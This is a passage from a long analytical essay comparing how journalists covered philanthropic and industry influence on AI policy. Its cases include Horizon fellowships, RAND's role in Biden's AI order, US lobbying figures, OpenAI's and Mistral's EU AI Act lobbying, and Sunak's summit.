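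Shaw (2026) made the boldest claim in a third article, headlined *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*. In May 2026 a nonprofit arm of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, flew a dozen aides to Austin for three days of tours, dinners and briefings with companies including Google, Nvidia and Dell. The group included senior counsels on the House subcommittee that oversees AI, and the legislative directors of two Democrats who co-chair their party's AI task force. Four days after the aides got back, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft federal AI law that would stop states from making new AI rules for three years. The trade association praised the draft.

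The draft ran to 269 pages, so most of it must have been written before the trip, though the dates look bad. It would also have required outside safety audits of large developers twice a year, so it did not only favor industry. Shaw showed that the companies got three days with the right people at a very useful time. It is unknown whether any clause changed as a result, just as it is unknown whether Blumenthal's fellow changed the licensing plan.

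Sludge's reporters were at least as hard on industry as Bordelon had been on the philanthropists. Moore called the trips "junkets" and the sponsor a "little-known group stacked with lobbyists". A count, 12 out of 15, supports the word "stacked", so it is easier to defend than "took over". These articles are evidence that some journalists treat corporate access as suspicious. They are weaker evidence about the press as a whole, because Sludge exists to investigate money in politics and has a much smaller audience than Politico.

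A three-day trip to Austin also differs from a fellowship in that it reaches people who already hold senior jobs and will keep them, whereas a fellow works for a year and often starts as a newcomer. The free-market R Street Institute's *Congressional Fellowship in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* falls between the two. It is a six-week, off-the-record course for serving congressional staff who want to explore the subject "through a market-oriented lens". Like Open Philanthropy in 2021, R Street says plainly what outlook it is promoting. Participants keep their government jobs, so the outside money pays for their education, not their salaries.

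### Horizon since 2023

Horizon has grown a good deal since the October report. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), a careers notice for the group starting work in 2027, puts the number of fellows and alumni at more than 100. It also announces a new senior level for people with roughly twelve or more years' experience, who will typically lead projects and advise "senior decision-makers". Junior fellows can go only to think tanks. The 2026 programme therefore has a better claim to influence in Washington than the one Politico's headline described.

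Horizon's funding is harder to judge. Zwetsloot said in 2023 that the plan had always been for Open Philanthropy to be one of several funders. According to Grantable, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, gave Horizon $11.8 million that year, more than four times what Horizon spent in its first year as an independent nonprofit. The 2024 donor list was longer and included $300,000 from the Daffy Charitable Fund, which runs donor-advised accounts, and about $105,000 from the American arm of Giving What We Can, an effective-altruist group. But most of that year's recorded money came through National Philanthropic Trust and Vanguard Charitable, so its original source is unknown. Horizon may have found new backers, or the old ones may be giving less visibly. A follow-up to the October report could start by asking which is true.

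Stretton's rule would remove the conflict of interest from both programmes, but fellows couldn't work on any issue that mattered to their funders. Horizon's and AAAS's AI specialists therefore couldn't do much on AI, and Congress would lose advice that it has been slow to fund itself. Zwetsloot accepted in 2023 that fellowships were not a long-term solution and that the government needed the expertise in-house. Three years later, *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign* (Irwin, 2026) found that no member of the House appeared to employ anyone who worked only on AI. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, was about to become the first, with a fellow recruited directly to his own staff.

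## Lobbyists and think tanks in Washington: coverage set against spending

Congress is short of its own AI specialists, and think tanks and lobbyists fill much of the gap. They can suggest the wording of a rule without joining anyone's staff. Between December 2023 and May 2024, Politico followed its two reports on fellows with four more articles about people trying to shape AI policy in Washington, three on the philanthropists' side and one on industry. Other newsrooms and watchdog groups wrote mainly about industry, usually by counting its lobbyists.

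### RAND and President Biden's AI order

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Its fourth section required companies building the most powerful models to report their training plans and safety-test results to the government. In mid-December, Brendan Bordelon's *Think Tank Tied to Tech Billionaires Played Key Role in Biden's AI Order* reported that RAND, a nonprofit research institute best known for advising the US military, had helped write the order. According to the article, a senior RAND scientist and other staff had sent the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in the fourth section.

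Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million that year. It says the first $5.5 million, given in April, paid for a training programme in technology policy and a research fund. Its *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* lists the other $10.5 million, given in October. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, could spend both gifts at his discretion.

RAND didn't deny helping with the executive order, and Matheny had acknowledged it days before Biden signed. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023), a summary of Bordelon's report, quotes the RAND spokesman Jeffrey Hiday as saying that the think tank researches critical topics and shares its work with policymakers. RAND also described its contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. An AI researcher told Politico, in a remark repeated by the opinion site Liberty Nation, that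 making the first recommendations for key provisions turned RAND from a source of technical help into an "influence operation". RAND and its critic largely agreed on what had happened but disagreed about whether a think tank should do it.

Of Politico's articles about the philanthropists, this one has the best evidence of influence, because it connects written drafts to a particular part of a government order. In a letter from the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), its senior Republican, Ted Cruz, later added to that evidence by pointing out that the order contained all six recommendations that RAND's Jeff Alstott had made to a Senate panel in September 2023. RAND may have persuaded the White House to adopt them, or Alstott may have been recommending in public what the drafters had already decided.

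The link between the donor and the order is much weaker. The October gift arrived in the same month the order was signed, too late to have paid for much of the drafting. Matheny had worked in Biden's White House until June 2022, before either gift, so he hardly needed a grant to be heard there. RAND also had plenty of other money. Its *How We're Funded* lists $102.8 million from the Air Force and the Army in the 2025 financial year, against $32.2 million from all foundations.

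To show that the gifts changed the order, a reporter would have to find a recommendation that RAND would not have made without them. Open Philanthropy's own explanation is that it had been impressed by Matheny's earlier work and paid for him to do more. A donor can shift policy that way without changing anyone's mind, by making one set of experts more numerous and better prepared.

Open Philanthropy supported RAND again after the order, in July 2024, and later gave $6 million for RAND's centre on technology and security, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Technology and Security Policy Center*. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* records another $2.5 million in May 2025, partly for a new centre to study China.

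Bordelon's report came as Congress was starting to ask about RAND. That same month the House Science Committee wrote about how NIST, the federal standards agency, was carrying out its duties under the order. The committee worried that research from groups like RAND might influence the work, according to DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND’s influence on AI safety body* (2023). Cruz went further in September 2024, asking RAND to name everyone who had worked on the order, everyone it had since hired from the federal government and everyone another organisation was paying to work at RAND.

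Some of Cruz's letter was far less careful than the journalism it cited. He wrongly called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies" and tied the order to a supposed plan to censor Americans. He had a better point about Matheny. In September 2023, a few weeks before Biden signed an order that would bind Anthropic, the company named Matheny one of five members of a trust that oversees it. That was a closer tie to an AI company than anything in the grant records, although Matheny had left the trust by the time Cruz wrote.

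### Chip exports, from both sides

Matheny was also the founding director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank that Open Philanthropy more or less created. Open Philanthropy committed $55 million over five years to launch it, according to the original announcement, which the grants site Granted AI reproduces. By 2021 the total had reached $97 million, nearly all of CSET's funding, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). CSET told Politico in 2023 that its donor didn't dictate its findings. The same assurance is easier to accept from RAND, which could have continued without the philanthropists' money.

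The Examiner used freedom of information requests to find out how Matheny, after joining the White House, had hired Benjamin Buchanan from CSET. Matheny used a law that lets the government borrow specialists from universities and think tanks. Buchanan then helped design limits on exporting advanced AI chips to China. Anthropic, in which Dustin Moskovitz had invested in early 2021, later urged President Trump to keep such limits. The Examiner reported that some people saw the arrangement as a conflict of interest.

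In Buchanan's favor, the documents also show that while Georgetown kept paying his salary, the government reimbursed it every month. Taxpayers therefore paid for his time in the White House, which makes his case different from the fellows'. Buchanan told the paper that he had followed every ethics rule, answered only to the president and senior White House staff, and was one of many experts whom both Biden and Trump had hired under the law.

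The reporter conceded that ties to CSET didn't prove its donors had dictated anyone's opinions, which is much more cautious than "shaped" in the headline. Anthropic's letter also came years after Buchanan joined the White House, and a company's later support for a policy is poor evidence that one of its investors caused it.

Nvidia, which makes the chips, wanted the opposite policy and got much of it. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, an article from Andrew Ng's education company DeepLearning.AI, put Nvidia's lobbying at $4.9 million in 2025, seven times the 2024 figure. It described big spenders as having "been rewarded", citing among other things the White House's reversal of its ban on selling advanced chips to China. (It also disclosed that Ng sits on Amazon's board.)

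These two articles concern opposite sides of one policy, and both rely mostly on timing to connect money to a decision. The Examiner had documents and a reply from its main subject, and it warned explicitly about what the ties couldn't prove. "Rewarded" has less support, since it assumes that the lobbying caused the reversal. On export controls, at least, the philanthropists' side got more careful coverage.

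### The safety groups' first lobbying reports

Politico's article on the culture clash between effective altruists and Washington's security experts, also from December 2023, described how newcomers worried about AI catastrophe got on with people who had worked on national security for years. It can help explain why some officials distrusted the movement's experts, but it didn't focus on a policy decision, so it can't show whether the movement's money changed a rule.

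Bordelon turned to covering registered lobbying in February 2024 with *AI Doomsayers Funded by Billionaires Ramp up Lobbying*. The Center for AI Policy and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund had each spent nearly $100,000 on lobbying in the last three months of 2023. Both groups were filing their first lobbying reports, so the "ramp up" in the headline was an increase from zero.

The Action Fund and the Center for AI Policy were very small organisations. The Action Fund had two employees and spent $139,139 in total in 2023, according to the nonprofit database Cause IQ. The Center for AI Policy reported $483,720 in lobbying between December 2023 and March 2025, or about $80,000 a quarter, according to Legis1, which tracks lobbying in Congress. Most of its filings listed the same broad subject, catastrophic risks from general-purpose AI. One listed a bill, a proposal to label AI-generated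 content.

Readers had good reason to care that philanthropists were now paying for lobbyists as well as researchers. But the spending showed only that the groups were taking part in the policy debate. By early 2024 Congress had passed no law of the kind they wanted, and the filings don't show that they had changed any draft.

*The Technoskeptic* criticised this article for leaving out industry's spending. Bordelon could have used public reports from the same quarter. For example, the lobbying database of the U.S. Senate (2024) contains a filing for $19.08 million that quarter from the address of the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby. That total covers every subject the Chamber lobbied on, but if just over 1% of it concerned AI, the Chamber matched the combined spending of both safety groups.

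"Doomsayers" was also a poor word for a news headline, because it implies that a forecast is foolish, and Politico could not know that.

### Industry's "new wave"

Three months later Bordelon reported that the companies were winning. *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, from May 2024, described a loose campaign led by IBM and Meta that also involved Nvidia, some smaller AI companies, a16z and Charles Koch. The campaign's lobbyists argued that advanced AI was more a business opportunity than a threat to humanity, and that strict safety rules would hand America's lead to China.

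Bordelon wrote that the campaign had "already caused" important lawmakers to tone down their warnings. His main examples were the two leaders of the House AI task force. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, had said in 2023 that the most advanced systems "freaked" him out. By the following spring, he wanted someone to identify the specific threat before he would legislate against it. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had spent months talking with IBM and its allies. He told Bordelon that his colleagues had become "much more realistic" and no longer expected an army of evil robots.

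Bordelon showed that industry lobbyists had access and that some politicians sounded less worried than before, but not that one caused the other. Todd Young, a Republican senator, offered another explanation in the same article, saying that people grew more comfortable with the government's existing steps as they learned more about AI. They learned much of it from lobbyists, so both explanations could be right.

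Lieu's record also makes the change look smaller. He was "freaked out" in 2023, but by July of that year he had already co-sponsored a bill to create a national commission to study AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress wants to regulate AI. Big Tech is eager to help*.

An effective altruist complained that this article made industry lobbying look like business as usual. The text gives that complaint little support. Bordelon called the companies' campaign an "influence web", much as he had called the philanthropists' a network, and he described Koch as a "libertarian billionaire". He also wrote that industry had changed lawmakers' rhetoric, but cited no comparable change in his report on the two safety groups. The headlines are better evidence for the complaint. Both articles mentioned billionaires, but Politico put them only in the headline about safety groups and used the neutral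 word "lobbyists" for the companies' side.

### How other outlets covered industry

Most other reporters began with lobbying records. Henshall (2024), in *Who is spending the most lobbying on AI policy?*, counted 451 organisations that lobbied the federal government on AI in 2023, up from 158 the year before. He wrote in his article for *TIME* that the amount they spent on AI was unknown. The list included trade unions, universities and the civil rights group NAACP, according to an extract that the forum user Espiritdescali posted. Henshall also reported that the companies supported regulation in public but tended to ask for permissive or voluntary rules in private meetings with Congress. Filings could not show this difference, but reporting it depends on trusting people who were in the meetings.

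The *Los Angeles Times* was less careful with its figures the year before. It wrote that technology interests, "especially OpenAI", were on a lobbying spree, citing the $94 million that 123 organisations had spent lobbying on AI and other issues in the first quarter of 2023. But those organisations included universities, the sum covered all their lobbying, and OpenAI was still looking for a chief congressional lobbyist. OpenAI spent $260,000 on lobbying in all of 2023, according to Axios' *2024 tech lobbying in review* (2025). Its influence came mostly from its chief executive, Sam Altman, who had met at least 100 lawmakers.

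In the same article, Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, said that no technology company had lobbied her on what to do about AI. The Associated Press explained in 2024 how this might have been true even while the industry was lobbying Congress. In its report, which ABC News carried as *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*, lobbyists described giving briefings and slide shows on how AI works without asking anyone to support or oppose a bill. Lawmakers came to trust them and would presumably listen when a bill did arrive.

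The AP reported that the campaign had succeeded, "according to lawmakers and lobbyists" who pointed to the lack of movement on AI bills. Members of Congress had introduced at least 48 AI bills in 2023 without a floor vote on any of them, according to Raw Story. This is weak evidence that the campaign worked, because Congress was passing very little on any subject, and lobbyists have a reason to take credit when their clients are paying for results.

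The AP's choice of sources also made the two sides harder to tell apart. Its most enthusiastic account of lobbying by education came from Varun Krovi, whom it introduced as a technology lobbyist. Krovi worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the two groups in Politico's February article. The AP named his employer but didn't explain that the group lobbied for stronger rules, so many readers will have assumed he represented the industry.

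The AP quoted Max Tegmark of MIT as an academic, who said that competing with industry lobbyists was like trying to explain something at a heavy metal concert. It didn't mention that he was also president of the Future of Life Institute, which did its own lobbying. Nirit Weiss-Blatt complains about this omission, though here the article was critical of industry. The AP did disclose its own grant for AI coverage from the Omidyar Network, which had also lobbied on AI.

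Public Citizen, a consumer group that campaigns for AI regulation, has produced the fullest counts of lobbyists. Its report *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026) found that 3,570 people lobbied on AI, data centres or self-driving vehicles at least once in 2025. That was 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 11% in 2022. Companies and their trade groups accounted for 82% of the activity and filled the first 30 places in the ranking. The Chamber of Commerce came first with 91 lobbyists, and a16z had 42. Public Citizen's *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* put the corporate share at 85% in 2023, using slightly different methods.

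These figures show that companies did most of the lobbying of Congress on AI, but they don't support Public Citizen's claim that the surge "has effectively throttled" federal regulation. A lobbyist who mentioned AI once all year counts the same as one who worked only on AI. The remaining 18% includes unions and universities, so it doesn't measure safety groups' lobbying alone.

The lobbying numbers are also easy to misread. In *AI Boom on K Street*, Moore (2026) reported in Sludge that 6,110 lobbyists were working on AI by 2025, a few paragraphs after giving the total as 3,570. The larger number counts each lobbyist once per client, so a person with five clients counts five times. Public Citizen had used the word "lobbyists" for both numbers.

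*AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* sets out the method behind Bloomberg Government's widely quoted figure of almost $130 million for AI lobbying in 2025. The figure covers only fees to outside lobbying firms and leaves out companies' own staff. But it includes the whole fee for any filing that mentioned AI, even if the filing also listed five other subjects. The search terms also included robotics and smart glasses.

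Not all of the $130 million comes from opponents of regulation. The Recording Industry Association of America paid lobbyists more than $1 million to protect copyright from AI companies, and the songwriters' society ASCAP paid its lobbyists more than Apple or Anthropic did. Bloomberg Government made clear to its readers that "AI lobbying" includes lobbying against AI companies. It also called the work "influence peddling", a term about as harsh as any Politico used for the philanthropists.

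Estimates of a16z's spending also depend on the method. Bloomberg Government reported that the firm paid outside firms $1 million for AI work in 2025, up more than 220% from 2024, which implies about $300,000 that year. Axios reported that a16z spent $1.7 million in 2024 on lobbying of all kinds. Comparing the Axios figure for 2024 with the Bloomberg Government figure for 2025 would wrongly suggest that a16z cut its lobbying in a year when it was expanding fast.

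### How the ratio changes with what one counts

A lobbying report covers one quarter's efforts to influence officials, while a grant may pay for several years of salaries, teaching and research. Part of the 2025 gift to RAND, for instance, went to its graduate school, and educating doctoral students is not lobbying. Adding grants to lobbying can also count the same money twice, once when a donor gives it to an advocacy group and again when the group spends it lobbying Congress.

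But leaving grants out would also mislead. RAND's drafts probably did more to shape federal AI policy in 2023 than anything the two safety lobbying groups did. Such work need not appear in lobbying reports at all, because the law exempts written information an official has requested.

The table compares sums from 2023 in five ways. The 5% and 20% shares are only illustrations. The figure for the five largest technology firms is a full-year estimate, scaled up from the $55.5 million that Raw Story reported for the first nine months.

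| What one counts | Money behind concern | Companies | Larger side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying in the last quarter: the two safety groups and the Chamber, all subjects | $0.2 million | $19.1 million | Companies, 95 to 1 |
| The same, if 5% of the Chamber's lobbying concerned AI | $0.2 million | $0.95 million | Companies, 5 to 1 |
| The year's gifts to RAND, and lobbying by OpenAI and a16z | $16 million | $1.2 million | Philanthropy, 13 to 1 |
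| Gifts to RAND plus the two safety groups, and lobbying by the five largest technology firms, all subjects | $16.2 million | $74 million | Companies, 5 to 1 |
| The same, if 20% of those firms' lobbying concerned AI | $16.2 million | $14.8 million | Roughly equal |

Each of these rows is defensible, but any of them could mislead readers if printed alone. The third is the worst comparison because it sets a donor's research grants against companies' lobbying and leaves out what companies spend on research and think tanks. Nobody can fully count that spending, because companies don't have to publish such gifts. The first two rows compare lobbying with lobbying, so they are the right ones for judging Politico's February article, which was about lobbying reports.

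Four of the six Politico articles on fellows, think tanks and lobbyists were about philanthropists and their allies, and two were about industry. That split was badly lopsided if coverage should follow reported lobbying. If it should instead follow evidence that someone helped write a rule, RAND deserved its own article, and nothing in the two industry articles was as concrete as the evidence about RAND. But these six are the articles people argued about, not a full count of what Politico published.

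The balance looks different outside Politico. *TIME*, the AP, the *Los Angeles Times*, Bloomberg Government and Sludge all wrote mainly about industry's lobbying, so people who read widely would have seen far more about corporate money than about philanthropists' money. But the coverage of corporate money mostly gave totals, while Politico's articles on the philanthropists named people and described their friends, employers and beliefs. Stories about people are more memorable and usually sound more sinister, which may be why the effective altruists felt singled out even though industry got more coverage.

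### Lobbying in 2025 and 2026

Industry's spending has grown a lot since those articles appeared. Moore put 2025 federal lobbying spending by 11 large technology companies at more than $105 million, including $17.9 million by Amazon and $13.1 million by Alphabet. In the first half of 2026, 11 technology companies and their main trade associations spent $41.8 million, about 10% more than a year earlier, according to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta remained the largest spender in the third quarter, with $5.9 million. All of these totals include lobbying unrelated to AI.

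The specialist AI companies spend less, but their spending has grown faster. In the first quarter of 2026 OpenAI spent $1 million and Anthropic $1.6 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). OpenAI's total was about four times what it spent in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending rose again in the second quarter, to nearly $2 million.

Two watchdogs, POGO and Issue One, give conflicting figures for lobbying by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) puts the three companies' spending at about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 23% more than in the second, which implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter. Issue One's figures for that quarter add up to only $4.4 million. POGO may have added the fees of outside lobbying firms to the companies' own totals, which normally include those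 fees already. A reporter who quoted Issue One for the second quarter and POGO for the third would report a rise of 70%.

This money has also become harder to assign to one side. Anthropic lobbied on AI safety standards, cybersecurity and export controls in the second quarter, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). It supports some rules that a16z has fought. But Anthropic and OpenAI both belong to the Data Center Coalition, a trade group that shares many members with a newer coalition of Meta, Microsoft, Google and a16z. A table with a single "industry" column would count Anthropic's safety lobbying as funding for the dismissal of AI risk.

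POGO quoted Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, as saying that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". That is wrong, and his own organisation's budget is a small piece of evidence against it, as is Anthropic's. Later in the article, POGO's reporter added that companies' positions vary and that some favour more oversight.

Issue One was blunter. Its headline accused the companies of spending to "buy influence", and it wrote that powerful corporations were "rewriting the rules to protect themselves". It reported, for example, that Meta had tried to add legal immunity for technology companies to a bill on children's safety online, and that the White House had stepped in so that the heads of Meta and Alphabet would not have to testify to the Senate. Of these two, only the second was a decision in the companies' favour, and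 Issue One didn't show that lobbying money had brought it about.

The safety groups have grown too, from a much lower base. The Action Fund's spending rose to $2.39 million in 2024, its first full year, according to the nonprofit database Siviq. That figure covers all the group's activities, and Meta now spends as much on federal lobbying alone in about five weeks. But POGO's and Issue One's totals covered only companies and their trade associations, so their readers didn't learn what the other side was spending. Politico had also left out the other side's spending in February 2024.

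## Brussels and London: company lobbying and the "doomer" network

Reporters in Brussels can often use freedom of information law to get a company's written lobbying requests, a detail that Washington's lobbying reports leave out. The best-known stories about companies in Brussels draw on these documents. Stories about groups worried about catastrophe, in both Brussels and London, have relied more on grants and personal connections, although the same law covers a charity's letters to officials.

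### What OpenAI asked for

The EU's AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in 2021, sorts AI by risk. It bans a few uses and sets strict requirements, such as human oversight, for "high-risk" ones, including many in employment and education. In 2022 officials were arguing over how to classify general-purpose systems, which people can use for almost anything. These included OpenAI's GPT-3, the forerunner of ChatGPT.

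Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, used freedom of information requests to find out what OpenAI had told them. His article for *TIME* drew on the Commission's records of meetings in June 2022 and March 2023. He also obtained a seven-page white paper that OpenAI sent in September 2022 to officials at the Commission and at the Council, which represents the member states. In it OpenAI asked for four main things:

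- General-purpose systems should not count as high-risk by default. OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not high-risk "by itself", though someone could put it to a high-risk use.
- Lawmakers should drop an amendment that made a system high-risk if people could mistake its text or images for human work. OpenAI thought a duty to label AI output would be enough.
- Companies should be able to update a system quickly for safety reasons, without waiting for a long official assessment.
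- Minor uses in employment and education should be exempt, such as drafting a job description, or exam questions for a person to edit.

On 14 June 2023 the European Parliament approved its version of the Act, which left out the amendment and no longer treated general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. Companies that built "foundation models", powerful systems trained on large amounts of data, would instead have a shorter list of duties, including risk assessments and disclosure of copyrighted training material. The text also exempted systems that merely assist a human decision. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups.

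The papers are better evidence of a company's aims than any American lobbying filing, but they are much weaker evidence that OpenAI caused the changes. OpenAI sent the white paper to the Commission and the Council, but the changes Perrigo described were in Parliament's text. Microsoft, Google and some politicians had made the same argument. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) reports that in March 2023, six months after the white paper, the two members of the European Parliament (MEPs) in charge of the Act were still proposing to classify systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. Axel Voss, a conservative MEP, objected that this would cover many harmless activities. OpenAI was also lobbying Parliament by then, with seven recorded meetings with MEPs that year, so it may have helped to change their minds, but the Commission's files don't show whether it did.

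*TIME* also presented the white paper as contradicting OpenAI's public calls for stronger rules, which is only partly fair. OpenAI wrote the paper two months before it released ChatGPT and eight months before its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Congress to license the most powerful models. The company may have changed its mind, and it is consistent to want licences for future systems but lighter duties for a tool that drafts job adverts. But there was also more recent evidence for the charge. In May 2023 Altman said OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the Act, though he later took this back.

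Perrigo printed OpenAI's reply that policymakers had requested the overview and that the Act had changed a great deal since. He also printed its statements that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI and had backed the new category of foundation models. He included a Commission source's recollection, favorable to OpenAI, that its staff had not explicitly asked for lighter rules at the first meeting. *TIME* published the white paper so readers could judge it for themselves.

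The article had faults. It called Parliament's version the "final text", although the hardest negotiations were still ahead. Both outside experts who assessed the white paper, Chander and Daniel Leufer of Access Now, worked for groups that wanted stricter rules. *TIME* named those groups but not their funders.

### Corporate Europe Observatory's evidence

The fullest record of company lobbying in Brussels comes from Corporate Europe Observatory, which describes itself as a "research and campaign group". It is funded mainly by foundation grants, and it wants the EU to shield its decisions from technology lobbyists, much as the EU is supposed to do with tobacco companies. Its reports tend to reach the same conclusion, but the documents in them are still worth reading.

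In *Byte by byte*, published in November 2023, the Observatory counted 97 meetings on AI that year between senior Commission officials and outsiders. Industry and trade associations had 84, civil society groups had 12, and academics had one. Google alone had ten. MEPs met a wider range of people, but 185 of their 277 meetings were still with industry.

The Observatory also obtained company papers from the Swedish government. Meta had sent member states a 134-page document that copied the negotiators' four-column layout, with Meta's own wording where the agreed text would go. A Microsoft paper dated 13 October responded to a plan to regulate foundation models in tiers. The press did not report that plan until 17 October, so someone had probably told Microsoft about the closed negotiations.

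All this is strong evidence of access, but the report, subtitled *How Big Tech undermined the AI Act*, came out before the negotiators reached a deal in December. According to a later report by Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), the deal dropped most of the binding duties that Parliament had proposed for general-purpose AI, leaving transparency rules for most models and stricter duties for those trained with the most computing power. Google had asked the negotiators to reject a separate tier for advanced models, but they created one. The companies won a lot but also lost something that mattered to them, so the Observatory's claim that they had "captured" the process is too strong.

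Corporate Europe Observatory's language about the companies can be as harsh as anything writers used against the philanthropists. In the subtitle of *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023), it accused them of a "covert defanging" of the Act, eight months before *Fortune*'s newsletter described Open Philanthropy as "covertly" wielding influence. Apple, Snap, TikTok and several trade associations rejected the group's wider accusations about EU digital law in responses listed in the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *NGOs accuse technology companies and associations of lobbying the EU*. Google and Meta did not respond.

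### Mistral and the former minister

Corporate Europe Observatory thought that Mistral AI, a French start-up, had done more than the American companies to weaken the Act. Mistral began work in spring 2023 and raised €105 million within weeks. Its main lobbyist was Cédric O, who had been France's secretary of state for digital affairs until 2022. The Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* (2023) describes how Mistral opened a Brussels office in summer 2023 with O in charge of EU relations. He also helped organise an open letter in which 150 European companies warned that the Act would damage Europe's competitiveness.

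While in government, O had told a conference in New York that "we need more regulation", even if Europe's rules ended up different from America's. He then worked for Mistral, which stood to gain from less regulation. According to the Observatory, France's ethics authority had barred him from lobbying his former government colleagues and from owning shares in technology companies. The Observatory also repeats reports that his Mistral shares earned him €23 million, though this gain was probably on paper because Mistral was not listed on a stock exchange.

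A former minister with privileged contacts and a large stake clearly has an interest, and the story closely resembles those about Open Philanthropy's ties to Anthropic. But the Observatory's account of O's influence over President Macron rests mostly on his reputation as someone the president listens to, and it doesn't identify a conversation that broke the ban. The clearest evidence that the state listened to French start-ups comes from Stanislas Polu, the founder of Dust, another start-up. After a dinner with Macron to which both companies were invited, Polu wrote that he had suggested something one week and seen the state announce it the next.

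By November 2023 France, Germany and Italy were reportedly opposing any rules for foundation models. Mistral argued that strict rules would stop Europe from building its own AI and leave it dependent on America. That argument is serious regardless of who funds it, but it looked weaker in February 2024, when Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft and a €15 million investment from the company. Luca Bertuzzi, a journalist who had covered the negotiations closely, asked whether the deal was already under way while Mistral was lobbying. Green MEPs asked the Commission to investigate whether Mistral had been a front for Microsoft. Their request does not establish that it was, and Mistral already had a reason to oppose the rules because they would have applied to its main product.

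Mistral has kept lobbying. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had called the final Act "perfectly manageable", but in July 2025 the company joined a call to pause it for two years, according to Sifted's *Mistral, Black Forest Labs join calls to pause AI Act* (2025). In spring 2026 it brought Brussels a 22-point plan for speeding up AI development in Europe, Rojas (2026) reports in *AI firms flex lobbying muscle on both side of Atlantic*.

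### The code of practice and the technical standards

The Act left many details for later. A voluntary code of practice would explain how makers of general-purpose models could comply, and private standards bodies would write technical requirements for high-risk systems. Few journalists follow this work, so the Observatory's reports have had an unusually large influence on what the public knows about it.

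*Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation of the code by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, found that nearly 400 organisations took part, but that the companies building models had many separate workshops with the chairs. Civil society groups had one, after the third draft, when, according to one participant, only minor changes were still possible. In the general meetings, participants typed questions into an app and voted on them. They could not unmute themselves and could react to other speakers only with emojis. Google had complained to the Commission that other participants heavily outnumbered the model developers. Both descriptions are accurate, but the workshops probably mattered more than the number of participants.

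The best find was two confidential papers in which Google and Microsoft asked, in identical wording, for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to move from the list of risks that companies must assess to an optional list. The next draft made that change. The identical wording shows coordination, and the timing makes influence plausible. To confirm it, a reporter would still need one of the drafters to explain the change, because other people also wanted a shorter list of mandatory risks.

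The investigation also covered the consultants who helped the Commission run the process. The lead firm, Wavestone, had won a partner award from Microsoft, and another, the think tank CEPS, had Google, Meta and Microsoft among its corporate members. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties were not automatically a conflict of interest but could be a political problem. The consultants mostly organised meetings and communications, but sources said they also reviewed or summarised comments used in the drafting, a task that requires independent judgement.

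Euronews covered the findings in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025), and its headline attributed the claim to a report. In June the two groups complained to the European Ombudswoman about the consultants, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025). The Commission published the final code on 10 July, after three drafts and a delay.

Corporate Europe Observatory's figures on AI standards are sound, but they don't fully support its conclusion. *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) identified 143 members of the European committee on AI standards, 55% of them from companies or consultancies and 9% from civil society, and concluded that "Big Tech" was writing the standards. But American companies supplied almost a quarter of the corporate representatives, or roughly one in ten committee members, about the same share as civil society. Consultants needn't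 reveal their clients, so the true share may be higher. Microsoft employees also regularly led the German, British and Irish delegations, which is better evidence for the Observatory's conclusion than the 55% figure.

### Rishi Sunak and the "doomers"

On 14 September 2023, a month before Brendan Bordelon's article on the Horizon fellows, Politico's European edition published Laurie Clarke's *How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans*. The article linked effective altruism to the British prime minister's turn towards AI safety shortly before he hosted an international summit on the subject.

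Sunak did change course in 2023. In March his government promised a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation. By the summer it had a £100 million taskforce on advanced AI, led by Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had just warned in the *Financial Times* about a race to "God-like AI". In September the taskforce named the Center for AI Safety, which Open Philanthropy had funded, as one of its first partners.

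Ties like these show that people worried about catastrophe had won official jobs and partnerships. To show that philanthropists' money changed Sunak's mind, a reporter would have to rule out other explanations, including the obvious possibility that the companies had warned him directly. Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street in May 2023. Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, briefed him that year on whether AI posed an existential threat, according to the New Statesman (2026).

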